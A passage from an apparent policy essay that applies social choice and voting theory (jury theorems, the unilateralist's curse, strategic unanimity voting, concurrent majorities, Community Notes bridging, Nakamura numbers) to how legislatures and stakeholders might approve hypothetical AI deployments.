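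Reviewers also differ in skill. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) extended the theory to such committees, where the best rule gives more weight to the votes of better judges. If a reviewer approves 90 per cent of good deployments and only 10 per cent of bad ones, changing that reviewer's vote from no to yes multiplies the odds that the deployment is good by 81, compared with about 9 for one of the original five. Because these factors multiply across reviewers, each vote should be weighted by the logarithm of its factor, which gives the better reviewer about two votes for every one held by an original reviewer.

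*A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, by Nitzan and Paroush, covers cases where a single expert should decide alone. If approval and refusal are equally likely to be correct, and wrongly approving is as harmful as wrongly refusing, a reviewer who is right 95 per cent of the time should overrule three dissenting colleagues who are each right 70 per cent of the time, but not four. In practice, it is hard to know who has this skill, because nobody has a long record of judging deployments like System A.

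In this model, only the number and skill of the people who approve matter. Four approvals from one party are as good as two from each of two parties. Concurrent consent therefore needs a different justification, such as that the blocs want or know different things.

### One optimist or one pessimist

The weakest rule, 1 of *n*, often applies by default. If five companies have each built a similar dangerous model, and no law stops them, any one of them can release its own. The companies may all care about the public, but the one that most underestimates the danger will decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

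Their historical example is the rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse*, a 2013 working paper, models how quickly the chance of a mistake grows as more actors are able to act alone. Each actor estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The actors are not selfish, and their estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor will wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with five it is 58 per cent.

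The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes a more favorable view of unilateral action. The unilateralist's curse model is consistent with this view, because when an action is good, having more independent actors makes it more likely that someone will take it. Freedom to act alone suits fields where most initiatives are good and people can undo the bad ones. Releasing a dangerous AI model, which other people can copy, does not fit these conditions well.

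A veto creates the opposite problem. If any one of five parties can block an action whose true value is +1, the chance that at least one will wrongly block it is 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the ruler of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if every object in the world weeps for him, but one giantess does not weep, so he is not released.

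One remedy is for anyone who can act alone to ask how good the action would be if everyone else had judged it too harmful, since only then does acting alone make a difference. Under the paper's assumptions about how good and bad actions are distributed, four actors should each go ahead only if they estimate the value at more than 1. By the same reasoning, four veto players should each block an action only if their estimate is below −1, and let it through if they have only mild doubts. Few legislators would accept that advice, and the calculation is too complicated for most real decisions. Bostrom and colleagues also consider simpler norms, such as deferring to a group vote or to an existing institution.

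### When reviewers rely on the same evidence

All these calculations assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, which may be the least realistic assumption. Suppose the five reviewers' only evidence is the deployer's own tests, which look satisfactory for 80 per cent of good deployments and 30 per cent of bad ones. All five will then vote the same way, so every threshold gives the same result, and 30 per cent of bad deployments pass even under unanimity. That figure could be much higher if the deployer publishes only the most flattering tests.

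Partial dependence is more likely. Suppose the reviewers all rely on the deployer's tests in half of cases and investigate separately in the other half, and an outsider cannot tell which has happened. Requiring 4 of 5 approvals lets through 77 per cent of good deployments and 16.5 per cent of bad ones. Requiring all 5 lets through 56 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. The fifth approval now blocks few additional bad deployments, but it still blocks about a fifth of all good ones.

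The votes also become harder to interpret. Five approvals now give odds of less than 4 to 1 that the deployment is good, down from 135 to 1. Four approvals and one refusal are better evidence, still giving odds of 14 to 1, because the refusal proves that the reviewers did not all copy the same answer.

*When Consensus Acquits* reaches a similar conclusion about courts whose judges may have been captured, for example by bribes or threats. An honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when all the judges agree. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which by tradition acquitted a defendant whom every judge had voted to convict. A similar rule for AI would be easy to defeat, since the reviewers could arrange for one of them to refuse approval.

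It would be more practical to make sure reviewers have different evidence. They could choose their own test cases or use separate laboratories. O'Keefe's research office would help more if its majority and minority staffs each ran their own tests.

### Strategic voting under unanimity

Another assumption is that each reviewer votes according to their own evidence, but a sensible reviewer may not do so when approval must be unanimous. Suppose a false refusal is twice as bad as a false approval, and one of the five reviewers finds a problem with a deployment. A refusal from this reviewer changes the result only if the other four approve. If those four have all found the deployment satisfactory, the odds are 14 to 1 that it is good despite the problem, so the reviewer should approve it.

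If every doubtful reviewer reasons this way, approvals become less informative, which makes it riskier to ignore a doubt. At equilibrium, doubtful reviewers approve about 75 per cent of the time, and no reviewer could do better by voting differently. Unanimity then lets through 78 per cent of good deployments and 39 per cent of bad ones. Under a 3 of 5 rule, the same reviewers have no reason to vote against their evidence, and the results are better on both counts, with 94 per cent of good deployments and 16 per cent of bad ones passing.

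In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved that juries can convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule. In their model, the risk of a wrong verdict approaches zero as the jury grows if conviction requires any fixed share of votes short of unanimity, but not if it requires every vote. Feddersen has cautioned that the model is abstract and leaves out the jurors' deliberation, according to Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*.

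The effect also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false approval is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false refusal, a doubtful reviewer on the panel of five should refuse even when the other four approve. Unanimity then works as its supporters expect. The ratio may be that high for an extremely dangerous model, but not for a system for which delay is also harmful.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replies that real juries differ from the model in two respects. Jurors talk to each other before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree usually causes a mistrial, after which the prosecution may try again. Coughlan found that either feature can make it rational for jurors to vote according to their evidence, and that unanimity then leads to fewer errors than any other rule.

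The argument about communication applies well to reviewers who share a goal. If all five honestly report their findings, they will all know that four are favourable and one is unfavourable, and they can agree on what to do. The formal threshold then hardly matters, but it does matter when some reviewers have a reason to hide or distort their findings.

The mistrial argument fits some deployments better than others. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the president could revise a rejected system and resubmit it to Congress, so a member's refusal would not be final. With System B, there may be no time for a second attempt, so a refusal would be closer to an acquittal.

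*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested these theories on groups of three and six people. Each group had to work out which of two jars it had been given. Each member privately drew a ball whose colour pointed to the right jar 70 per cent of the time. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed unanimity to choose the jar that stood for conviction. Some groups also held a straw poll before the final vote.

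Under unanimity without a straw poll, theory predicts that people whose ball indicates innocence will vote to convict 31 per cent of the time in groups of three and 65 per cent in groups of six. The actual rates were a little over a third and nearly a half. People did vote strategically, though the larger groups did so less than predicted. Yet unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. This is probably because people occasionally vote erratically, and under unanimity a single stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction. Interpreting a coloured ball is far simpler than interpreting an AI safety report, but the experiment suggests that strict rules keep much of their protective effect even when some people vote against their evidence.

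### The incentive to study the evidence

So far we have treated each reviewer's skill as fixed, but it depends partly on effort. Reading a long test report is tedious, and everyone benefits from a better decision, so each reviewer is somewhat tempted to leave the work to the others. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, examined how the voting rule affects this temptation and found that a rule close to unanimity can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. This requirement applies whatever the members want and however much effort the information takes to get.

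People have little incentive to study a decision they are unlikely to affect. When approval must be unanimous, a reviewer affects the outcome only if everyone else approves. Suppose there are five reviewers. If the other four each approve 80 per cent of good deployments, they will all approve a given good one 41 per cent of the time, so a careful fifth review might well matter. If they each approve only 60 per cent, the figure falls to 13 per cent. The fifth reviewer can then expect somebody else to block the deployment, and may not read the report.

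This counts against unanimity rules for new AI systems, because accurate information about them is hard to obtain. It also suggests that a legislature should have testing facilities and expert staff before it adopts a high threshold. A legislature that can't evaluate System A would gain little by raising its requirement from three fifths to four fifths, and the change might give each member less reason to learn about the system.

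Disagreement among members can strengthen their incentive to gather information. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, found that, under a given voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more information. If the designer can choose both the members and the rule, the best committee in Zhao's model uses unanimity. One member leans moderately towards one decision and casts the deciding vote, while the others lean strongly the other way and supply the information. An opposition party with its own technical staff might therefore examine System A more thoroughly than five neutral experts would, because it has the most to lose from a false approval.

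## Who has to agree, and why party matters

The parties to a real deployment decision, unlike reviewers who share a goal, often want different things, and System A might help one of them by harming another. In that case, a consent requirement also has to protect people from decisions made at their expense.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The economists Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future decisions they will be on. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes two costs. External costs are the losses that other people's decisions will impose on this person. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, when the person can veto anything harmful. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which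 rise as more people have to agree, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule is the *q* that minimizes *C*(*q*) + *D*(*q*), where *C*(*q*) and *D*(*q*) are the external and decision-making costs when *q* people must agree.

The table applies this to System A in a legislature of 100, using invented numbers. The external cost is what an average member expects to lose if a government uses the system against that member's side.

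| Approvals needed | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total | Total if agreement costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 51 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 67 | 22 | 14 | 36 | 92 |
| 80 | 12 | 30 | 42 | 162 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of these five rules, requiring 67 approvals is best in ordinary times. If a second terrorist cell made delay five times as costly, requiring 51 would be slightly better. A person who cared only about decision-making costs would always choose one-person rule. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, concedes that dictatorships are efficient in this limited sense.

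Majority rule has no special status in this model, because neither cost changes abruptly at half plus one. Larger potential losses justify higher thresholds. Buchanan and Tullock's example is a zoning board that may need near-consensus among neighbouring owners before it changes the permitted use of a plot. A selective prosecution can harm someone far more than a factory next door, so the same reasoning favours a higher threshold for System A than for an ordinary law.

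However, the model assumes that people don't know which side they will be on. Buchanan and Tullock warn that the model has little relevance to a society split into predictable coalitions, one of which already has the advantage. Legislators voting on System A know which party they belong to. In the chamber with parties of 67 and 33 seats, the smaller party's external costs stay at their maximum for every threshold up to 67, because the larger party can supply all the votes needed.

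At a threshold of 68, the larger party needs one opposition vote, and at 80 it needs 13. The threshold would have to be 84 to guarantee 17 opposition votes, a majority of the smaller party. If the next election split the seats 55 to 45, a threshold of 84 would require 29 opposition votes, nearly two thirds of that party. Concurrent consent would adjust automatically, requiring 23 of the 45.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority and Lijphart's mutual veto

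The classic defence of concurrent consent comes from John C. Calhoun, the nineteenth-century US vice-president, whose works are collected in *Union and Liberty*. He contrasted a numerical majority, which is a majority of people, with a concurrent majority, which needs the agreement of every major interest. He thought weaker safeguards would fail because the dominant party can interpret a written constitution to suit itself, and dividing the government into branches achieves little if the same majority controls them all.

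American history gives some support to the point about branches. The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* summarises an argument by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes that Congress does not meaningfully check a president of its own party. One party had controlled the government more often than not since 1832. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* notes that Democratic Congresses investigated Watergate, domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra affair under Republican presidents. Without the filibuster, the three approvals in O'Keefe's bill could therefore amount to one party's approval. Divided government does not guarantee an effective check either. *Party divisions and separation of powers* (2020) notes that disagreements among Democrats delayed the House's impeachment inquiry into President Trump for many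 months.

The greatest weakness of Calhoun's theory is that, in practice, a bloc's veto protects whoever controls the bloc. Calhoun wanted to protect the South as a minority, but its veto would have belonged to its white leaders, and the enslaved people they ruled would have had no say. Infoplease's *Calhoun, John Caldwell* notes that his ideas are associated with slavery. *Notes on John C. Calhoun, A Disquisition on Government* makes the general objection that Calhoun assumed each interest was uniform and that every citizen clearly belonged to one.

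The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed a modern version of government by mutual consent for divided societies, in which the main groups govern together in a grand coalition, share posts in proportion to their size, run their own cultural affairs and hold a mutual veto. In *Consensus Model of Democracy*, Lijphart (2012) argues that majority rule is dangerous where the same minority always loses, as Catholics did in Northern Ireland, because that minority may stop being loyal to the state.

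Mutual vetoes can cause deadlock. Lijphart replies, according to the study notes *Lijphart democracy in plural societies*, that each group will want to preserve the system and so will avoid paralysing it. Horowitz (2014), however, argues in *Ethnic Power Sharing* that groups often block progress on the very questions the agreement was meant to settle, and that the majority comes to resent the arrangement. Majorities also tend to accept minority vetoes only when they are temporarily weak themselves. Horowitz counts only about 20 countries that adopted any form of power-sharing, out of 78 with serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010.

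Wolff and Cordell list eight classic examples of Lijphart's model in *Power Sharing*. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium had long periods of stability, while Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia did not. Horowitz would remove Malaysia from the list because it never had a minority veto. The countries differ in so many other ways that we can learn little about the veto itself by comparing them.

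Horowitz's account of Nigeria is more encouraging. When military rule was ending in 1978, after a civil war, every ethnic group feared more violence and none knew who the next victims would be. They agreed to require a winning presidential candidate to have support spread across two thirds of the states. Their uncertainty was close to what Buchanan and Tullock's model requires. By the same logic, a cross-party rule for System A would be easiest to adopt before either party knew who would be in power when the software was ready.

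### Parties that expect to lose power

Supporters of cross-party consent can argue that it filters out abuse. Each party may soon be in opposition, so each should refuse a tool it would fear in the other's hands. Both should still approve System B, because a blackout hurts both parties' voters and protecting the grid gives neither party power over the other.

Suppose a party expects to control System A for a share *p* of the system's working life. Each year of control is worth *b* to the party, and each year as a target costs it *h*. The party gains from approval only if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently

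*p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*)

If being a target is three times as bad as control is good, a party should approve only if it expects to govern more than three quarters of the time. Two parties cannot both expect that unless at least one is too optimistic. Whenever both parties would lose more as a target than they would gain from control, and they agree on the odds of governing, at least one should refuse. If being a target is only half as bad as control is good, both will approve as long as each expects to govern more than a third of the time.

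The prospect of losing office matters to this argument mainly because it might keep the governing party from abolishing the consent requirement. The opposition doesn't need to expect a turn in government to have a reason to veto System A, and it has even more reason if it never expects one. Calhoun doubted that the prospect of defeat would restrain the governing party, arguing that insecure tenure and bitter contests make parties more oppressive. System A could make abolishing the requirement more tempting, since a government that can prosecute its rivals may no longer expect to lose to them.

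The opposition also needs to know what the system can do. If it underestimates *h*, it will approve a tool it should fear. O'Keefe's minority staff would help, but they need access to the evidence. Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the minority party oversight tools, such as the power to subpoena witnesses, when one party controls the government.

Party leaders may not represent the people most at risk. Kang (2019) observes in *The Problem of Irresponsible Party Government* that American parties are perhaps as competitive as ever but unusually unresponsive to average citizens. Leaders could approve System A on condition that it never searched elected officials' records, leaving activists and donors exposed. They might even welcome prosecutions of a rival faction in their own party.

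The most serious gap is that neither party protects some people, such as foreigners and prisoners who cannot vote. If the harm falls on them, *h* is close to zero for both parties, and both will approve. The 2003 restriction on Total Information Awareness had this gap because it exempted some foreign intelligence work. These groups need rights that courts will enforce whatever the parties agree to.

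### Buying and withholding consent

A party can also approve a deployment it dislikes in return for an unrelated favour, or refuse a good one until it gets such a favour. High thresholds encourage this, as Buchanan and Tullock explain. At a low threshold, if one voter asks too much, the others can turn to somebody else. Under unanimity, every voter's consent is needed, so each can try to capture the whole benefit of the agreement. Concurrent consent between two parties is a form of unanimity, because neither can be replaced. A hold-out is most powerful in an emergency. If each hour of a blackout costs $10 million, it could be worth conceding almost that much to get the opposition's approval for System B an hour earlier.

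A dispute over one matter can also delay another. In January 2026, a US spending package stalled in the Senate over funding for the Department of Homeland Security, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Senators agreed to negotiate that funding separately, but several agencies still ran out of money on 31 January. The House passed the remaining five bills by 217 votes to 214 on 3 February, as Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package*. The AI provisions in the package had to wait for the dispute to end, and the vote doesn't show how many members supported them. Permission for System A could likewise pass inside a bill that paid for hospitals in opposition districts.

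Some bargaining is useful. If the opposition consents in return for an independent audit, or a ban on searching political donors' records, the deal makes System A safer. Buchanan and Tullock cite the economist Knut Wicksell's idea that some spending programmes that could not win even a majority under the usual methods of taxation might quickly win near-unanimous support if the rules required it, because negotiators would have to find a way to pay for them that suited almost everyone.

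A trade is more troubling when the people who receive the favour are not the ones who suffer the harm. Congress could require a separate vote on each deployment, with nothing else in the bill. This would make trades more visible but would not stop leaders from making private promises about other bills.

### Stakeholders outside the legislature

Consent need not come only from political parties. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose vetoes within universities, funding agencies and other institutions whose AI research could have military uses. They argue that ethics reviews produce paperwork instead of refusals because responsibility is spread among many people and an institution that turns down military money falls behind less scrupulous competitors. Their veto would apply to the transfer and deployment of technology, but not to research or publication.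 Only defined dangers, such as surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, would trigger it, and vetoes could be appealed.

Sahoo and colleagues want affected communities to hold this power directly, because they know about harms that outsiders may overlook. Yet the paper's sample committee has at least two academics, one ethicist or policy expert, and two community representatives. If a committee of five decided by majority, the academics and the expert could outvote the community representatives, who could block a project on their own only if approval took four votes or required their separate consent.

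The paper's historical precedents partly support its argument. Institutional review boards can stop unethical medical research, and American regulators required them after the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. But the boards protect only the people in a study, not those its results may later harm. Nuclear inspections helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine, when some forecasters had expected 20 or 30 by the 1980s. But the inspectors cannot impose sanctions, and a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions against itself or an ally.

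Sahoo and colleagues also offer a mathematical model, in which a chain of six institutions with no veto enforces responsibility at 13 per cent of the maximum. They assume that enforcement is 100 per cent with a veto. Their measure of harm also leaves out useful deployments that a veto might block, so false refusals appear harmless. They do acknowledge that hostile interests could capture the committees.

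Somebody must also decide who counts as a stakeholder. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) include everyone affected, which may mean the whole public, and would first ask them whether to use AI for the task at all. Since few of these people are experts, advocacy groups or regulators could represent them. Some groups may deserve more weight than others, and the paper suggests a deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights. But somebody has to choose the council. Buchanan and Tullock faced a similar regress and assumed unanimous agreement on the first set of rules. In practice, a legislature would probably choose, so the governing party might select the stakeholders who are supposed to restrain it.

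The case for a veto varies from group to group:

- **Companies** can already decline to build a system, but a veto over other firms' deployments would let them block competitors.
- **Workers** have a strong claim when software will monitor or replace them, and works councils in some countries already have a say over such software. They have a weaker claim over System B, since a whole city depends on the grid.
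- **Affected communities** are hard to define for System A, which could search anyone's records. A civil liberties group might speak for potential suspects, but they did not elect it.
- **Foreign states** have a good claim if a system could harm their people. A neighbour on the same grid might lose power if System B disconnected the wrong equipment. But its veto would be disastrous if that neighbour were behind the attack.

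No rule can give every affected person a veto. Rae (1975) makes this argument in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* against the tradition from Calhoun to Buchanan and Tullock. Anyone who vetoed System B, for example, would impose a longer blackout on people who had not consented to that. It makes more sense to give most groups a right to see the evidence and object, and to reserve vetoes for those who face serious harm and have no other protection.

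### Community Notes

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A majority originally decided which notes were helpful. In March 2022, the platform replaced that rule with a "bridging" algorithm that looks for agreement across viewpoints, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) describe in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*.

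Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the core of the algorithm. A rating can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the algorithm predicts it as

rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline, *i*ᵤ is the rater's usual generosity and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the rater's and the note's positions on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from patterns in the ratings. To appear under a post, a note needs a helpfulness score (*i*ₙ) of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint score (*f*ₙ) between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass further tests.

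Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 20 have a viewpoint of −1, and the baseline plus generosity is 0.3 for everyone. If all 80 rate a note 1 and all 20 rate it 0, the note's average rating is 0.8. But the equation fits these ratings exactly with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a note viewpoint of 0.5, so the note fails despite 80 per cent support. If each group instead gives an average rating of 0.8, helpfulness is 0.5 and the note's viewpoint is zero, so the note can pass.

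The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. A note that would eventually score 0.5 needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This guards against flukes, but good notes can fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte studied 529,847 unpublished notes that met the other core tests and found that a third would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44 per cent got no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

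X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, or 11 per cent. Laprevotte puts the average delay at 26 hours after the original post. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) measured from when the note was written and found a mean of 21.7 hours and a median of 6.2, so some very slow notes pull up the average. The published notes seem fairly reliable. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, reports the criticism that bridging may neglect verifiable but contentious claims.

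It is also much easier to manipulate the algorithm into suppressing notes than into publishing them. Laprevotte estimates that one established account can suppress 24 per cent of the notes it targets, whereas five accounts can get only 4 per cent of their targets published. Laprevotte's alternative publishes more notes by comparing each one with notes that X has already accepted. It cuts the share suppressed to 6 per cent but raises the share falsely promoted to 18 per cent.

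A legislature could also give more weight to support that party loyalty does not predict, using members' voting records to place them on a scale of viewpoints. But the formula would be less reliable in a legislature. Laprevotte describes a system with about 1.5 million raters, most of whom have little to gain from any one note. A few hundred legislators can trade votes, and party leaders who knew the formula could tell some members to vote with the other party.

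Raters also judge a short public text, whereas legislators would have to judge complex and perhaps classified software. Mistakes about notes are easier to correct too. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a published note can lose its status when new ratings arrive. Withdrawing approval from System A, however, would not undo the prosecutions it had already started. Even the median delay of six hours would be far too long for a hospital waiting for System B to restore its power.

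## What social choice theory says about supermajorities

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its best-known result about thresholds comes from *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952), which proved that with two options, only majority rule meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, which may be a tie. It must treat voters alike, so that the result stays the same if two people exchange ballots (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so that the result switches if every voter switches sides (neutrality). And if an option is tied or ahead, one more vote for it must make it the winner (positive responsiveness).

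A supermajority rule with refusal as the default breaks only neutrality. Suppose System A needs 60 of 100 votes for approval. If 55 members vote for it and 45 against, it fails. If all 100 switch sides, it has 45 votes and fails again. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* makes the same point about a three-fifths rule for new government spending, which gives each voter one vote but does not treat spending and not spending alike. Concurrent consent also breaks anonymity, because the result depends on which blocs the votes come from.

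The theorem does not show that a rule ought to be neutral. Neutrality seems fair when the choice is between two flag designs, but less obviously so when it is between letting software choose whom to prosecute and waiting.

### What each side stands to lose

Douglas Rae proposed that majority rule gives each member the lowest chance of being on the losing side, which means voting for something that fails or against something that passes. Taylor (1969) proved this in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Suppose five members each vote yes or no with equal probability, independently of one another. Each member gets the result they voted for 69 per cent of the time under a 3 of 5 rule, 62.5 per cent under a 4 of 5 rule and 53 per cent under unanimity.

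This result assumes that both kinds of disappointment matter equally. Suppose instead that an unwanted deployment costs each opponent *c* times as much as a refusal costs each supporter. The group's total loss is then lowest if it approves only when yes votes outnumber no votes by more than *c* to 1, which means a share of the vote above

*c*/(1 + *c*)

The threshold is a bare majority if *c* is 1, three fifths if it is 1.5, and two thirds if it is 2. A legislator who wants a two-thirds threshold for System A is in effect claiming that an opponent would lose about twice as much from the system as a supporter would lose without it.

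That claim is plausible in ordinary times. A supporter loses a useful investigative tool, while an opponent may lose their liberty. Melissa Schwartzberg's 2013 history of supermajority rules, *Counting the Many*, traces a similar argument to Rousseau and Condorcet, who valued supermajorities where a wrong decision carried a grave risk, such as convicting an innocent person. They were partly concerned with errors of judgment, like those of the five reviewers, but the argument from unequal losses holds even when everyone has the facts right.

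For System B, *c* may be well below 1. If a refusal harms each supporter four times as much as an unwanted deployment harms each opponent, the formula gives a threshold of one fifth. But a threshold below half can let opposing groups keep reversing each other's decisions. Freixas and Kurz (2017), in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*, describe a committee in which one group favours variant A of a proposal, everyone else favours variant B, and each side has enough votes to change the decision, so the committee could switch between the two forever. If any 20 members out of 100 could turn System B on and any other 20 could turn it off, the grid would be little safer.

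### The case for majority rule

McGann (2004) argues in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. A higher threshold helps a minority block a change, but the minority then also needs more allies to undo something that already harms it.

In a hypothetical committee of eight, three members want to limit System A to terrorism cases, three want outside audits, and two want approval to expire after a year. If a decision takes five votes, any two of these groups can decide together, so the pair has as much bargaining power as either trio. If it takes six, the two trios can decide together and ignore the pair. If it takes seven, every group has a veto. The pair can then block a bad version, but it can't remove one already in force unless both trios agree.

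A high threshold also makes a law's wording hard to change, but technology can change the law's effects without a vote. A privacy law that worked when clerks searched government records by hand may protect almost nobody once System A can merge those records, yet updating the law would take a supermajority.

These objections apply mainly to rules that make every change difficult. A legislature could require 67 votes to approve System A and only 51 to withdraw approval or tighten the privacy law. McGann's argument also depends on losers being able to find new allies later. A government that used System A to prosecute opposition leaders would make that harder, so the argument is weakest in the cases that threaten minorities most.

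Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules count some citizens' judgments for more than others' and so fail to treat citizens with equal respect. In a 2005 referendum in British Columbia, an electoral system recommended by a citizens' assembly won 57.7 per cent of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60 per cent. Schwartzberg adds that a minority veto is as likely to help the powerful as the vulnerable, citing senators who used the filibuster against civil rights laws.

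However, Schwartzberg accepts that a bias against action may be justified in a few cases, such as jury verdicts and a restricted set of civil and political rights. There is a good case that both exceptions apply to System A, because it helps decide whom to prosecute and could silence the opposition. They don't apply to software that schedules road repairs, even if it is very advanced.

In *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, Posner replies that Schwartzberg criticises supermajorities for favouring the status quo but then favours it by other means, such as requiring a legislature to pass a constitutional amendment in two majority votes at different times. Her position may be inconsistent, but the two-vote rule is a useful alternative to a high threshold. Two votes on System A, six months apart, would give legislators time to study the test results without giving any minority a veto.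 The rule would do little to restrain a party that held a majority throughout.

### Three versions of System A

May's theorem covers only two options, whereas legislators can usually amend a proposal's scope, safeguards and duration. Suppose a chamber of 99 has three blocs of 33 members, and each bloc prefers any of three versions of System A to no system. The first version can be used only to investigate terrorism, the second can be used for all crimes but has outside audits, and the third can be used for all crimes without audits but expires after a year.

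| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Terrorism only | Audited | One-year |
| 2 | Audited | One-year | Terrorism only |
| 3 | One-year | Terrorism only | Audited |

Blocs 1 and 3 prefer the terrorism-only version to the audited version. Blocs 1 and 2 prefer the audited version to the one-year version. Blocs 2 and 3 prefer the one-year version to the terrorism-only version. Each version therefore loses to another, a pattern social choice theorists call a cycle.

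Whoever sets the order of votes can choose the winner. If the chamber first votes between the terrorism-only and audited versions, the terrorism-only version wins and then loses to the one-year version. An agency that wanted the widest scope and no audits would therefore bring up the one-year version last. If the chamber instead began with the audited and one-year versions, the audited version would win and then lose to the terrorism-only version.

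Each of these votes is 66 to 33, exactly two thirds, so a two-thirds rule still allows the cycle. Unanimity ends the cycle, but only because no version can defeat another. Whichever version the chamber approves first will stay, even though 66 members prefer a different one. This favors whoever proposes first, which in O'Keefe's plan is the president.

### How high a threshold prevents cycles

The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura found the general condition in 1979. It depends on winning coalitions, which are groups with enough votes to make a decision. The smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common is the rule's Nakamura number. As *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games* (2011) explains, a rule is certain to leave at least one alternative unbeaten only if there are fewer alternatives than this number. For a *q* of *n* rule with *q* below *n*, Freixas and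 Kurz give the number as

*n*/(*n* − *q*), rounded up

A cycle of *k* versions requires *k* winning coalitions, each preferring one version to the next. Nobody can belong to all of them, because that person's own preferences would be circular. Everyone must therefore be missing from at least one coalition. Each coalition leaves out at most *n* − *q* people, so a cycle is possible only if *k*(*n* − *q*) is at least *n*.

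| Votes needed out of 100 | Nakamura number | Most alternatives with no risk of a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 | 3 | 2 |
| 67 | 4 | 3 |
| 76 | 5 | 4 |
| 97 | 34 | 33 |
| 100 | Infinite | Any number |

A threshold of 60 votes gives no better guarantee against cycles than a bare majority. Refusal also counts as an alternative, so ruling out cycles among three versions of System A and refusal would take 76 votes. If legislators had three options each for scope, safeguards and duration, there would be 27 versions plus refusal, and the threshold would be 97 votes.

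The Nakamura number is also infinite whenever the rule has a veto player. The United States could block any deployment in MacAskill's international project, so votes on deployment there could never cycle, however many versions the members considered. The members could replace one version with another only if the United States preferred the change. The veto makes decisions more stable by giving one country more control over them.

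Scope, safeguards and duration may also be matters of degree, with no limit on the number of versions. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, studied this case. He assumed that preferences are continuous, so very small changes never cause a sudden jump in how much someone likes a package, and convex, so anyone who prefers two packages to a third also prefers a compromise between them to the third. With *m* policy dimensions, some package is certain to be unbeaten only if the threshold exceeds

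*m*/(*m* + 1)

of the voters. One dimension requires more than half, two require more than two thirds, and three require more than three quarters, or 76 votes out of 100. With ten dimensions the figure is 91.

These conditions cover every possible pattern of preferences, however unlikely. If people's views are similar enough, a much lower threshold is sufficient. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) showed that a 64 per cent threshold eliminates all cycles if two assumptions hold. The first restricts individual preferences; in the standard example, each voter has an ideal package and likes others less the further they are from it. The second restricts how those ideals are distributed. Roughly, they must be most common around a single centre and thin out smoothly, without separate clusters. The 64 per cent figure is 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2 per cent, rounded up, where *e* is the base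 of natural logarithms.

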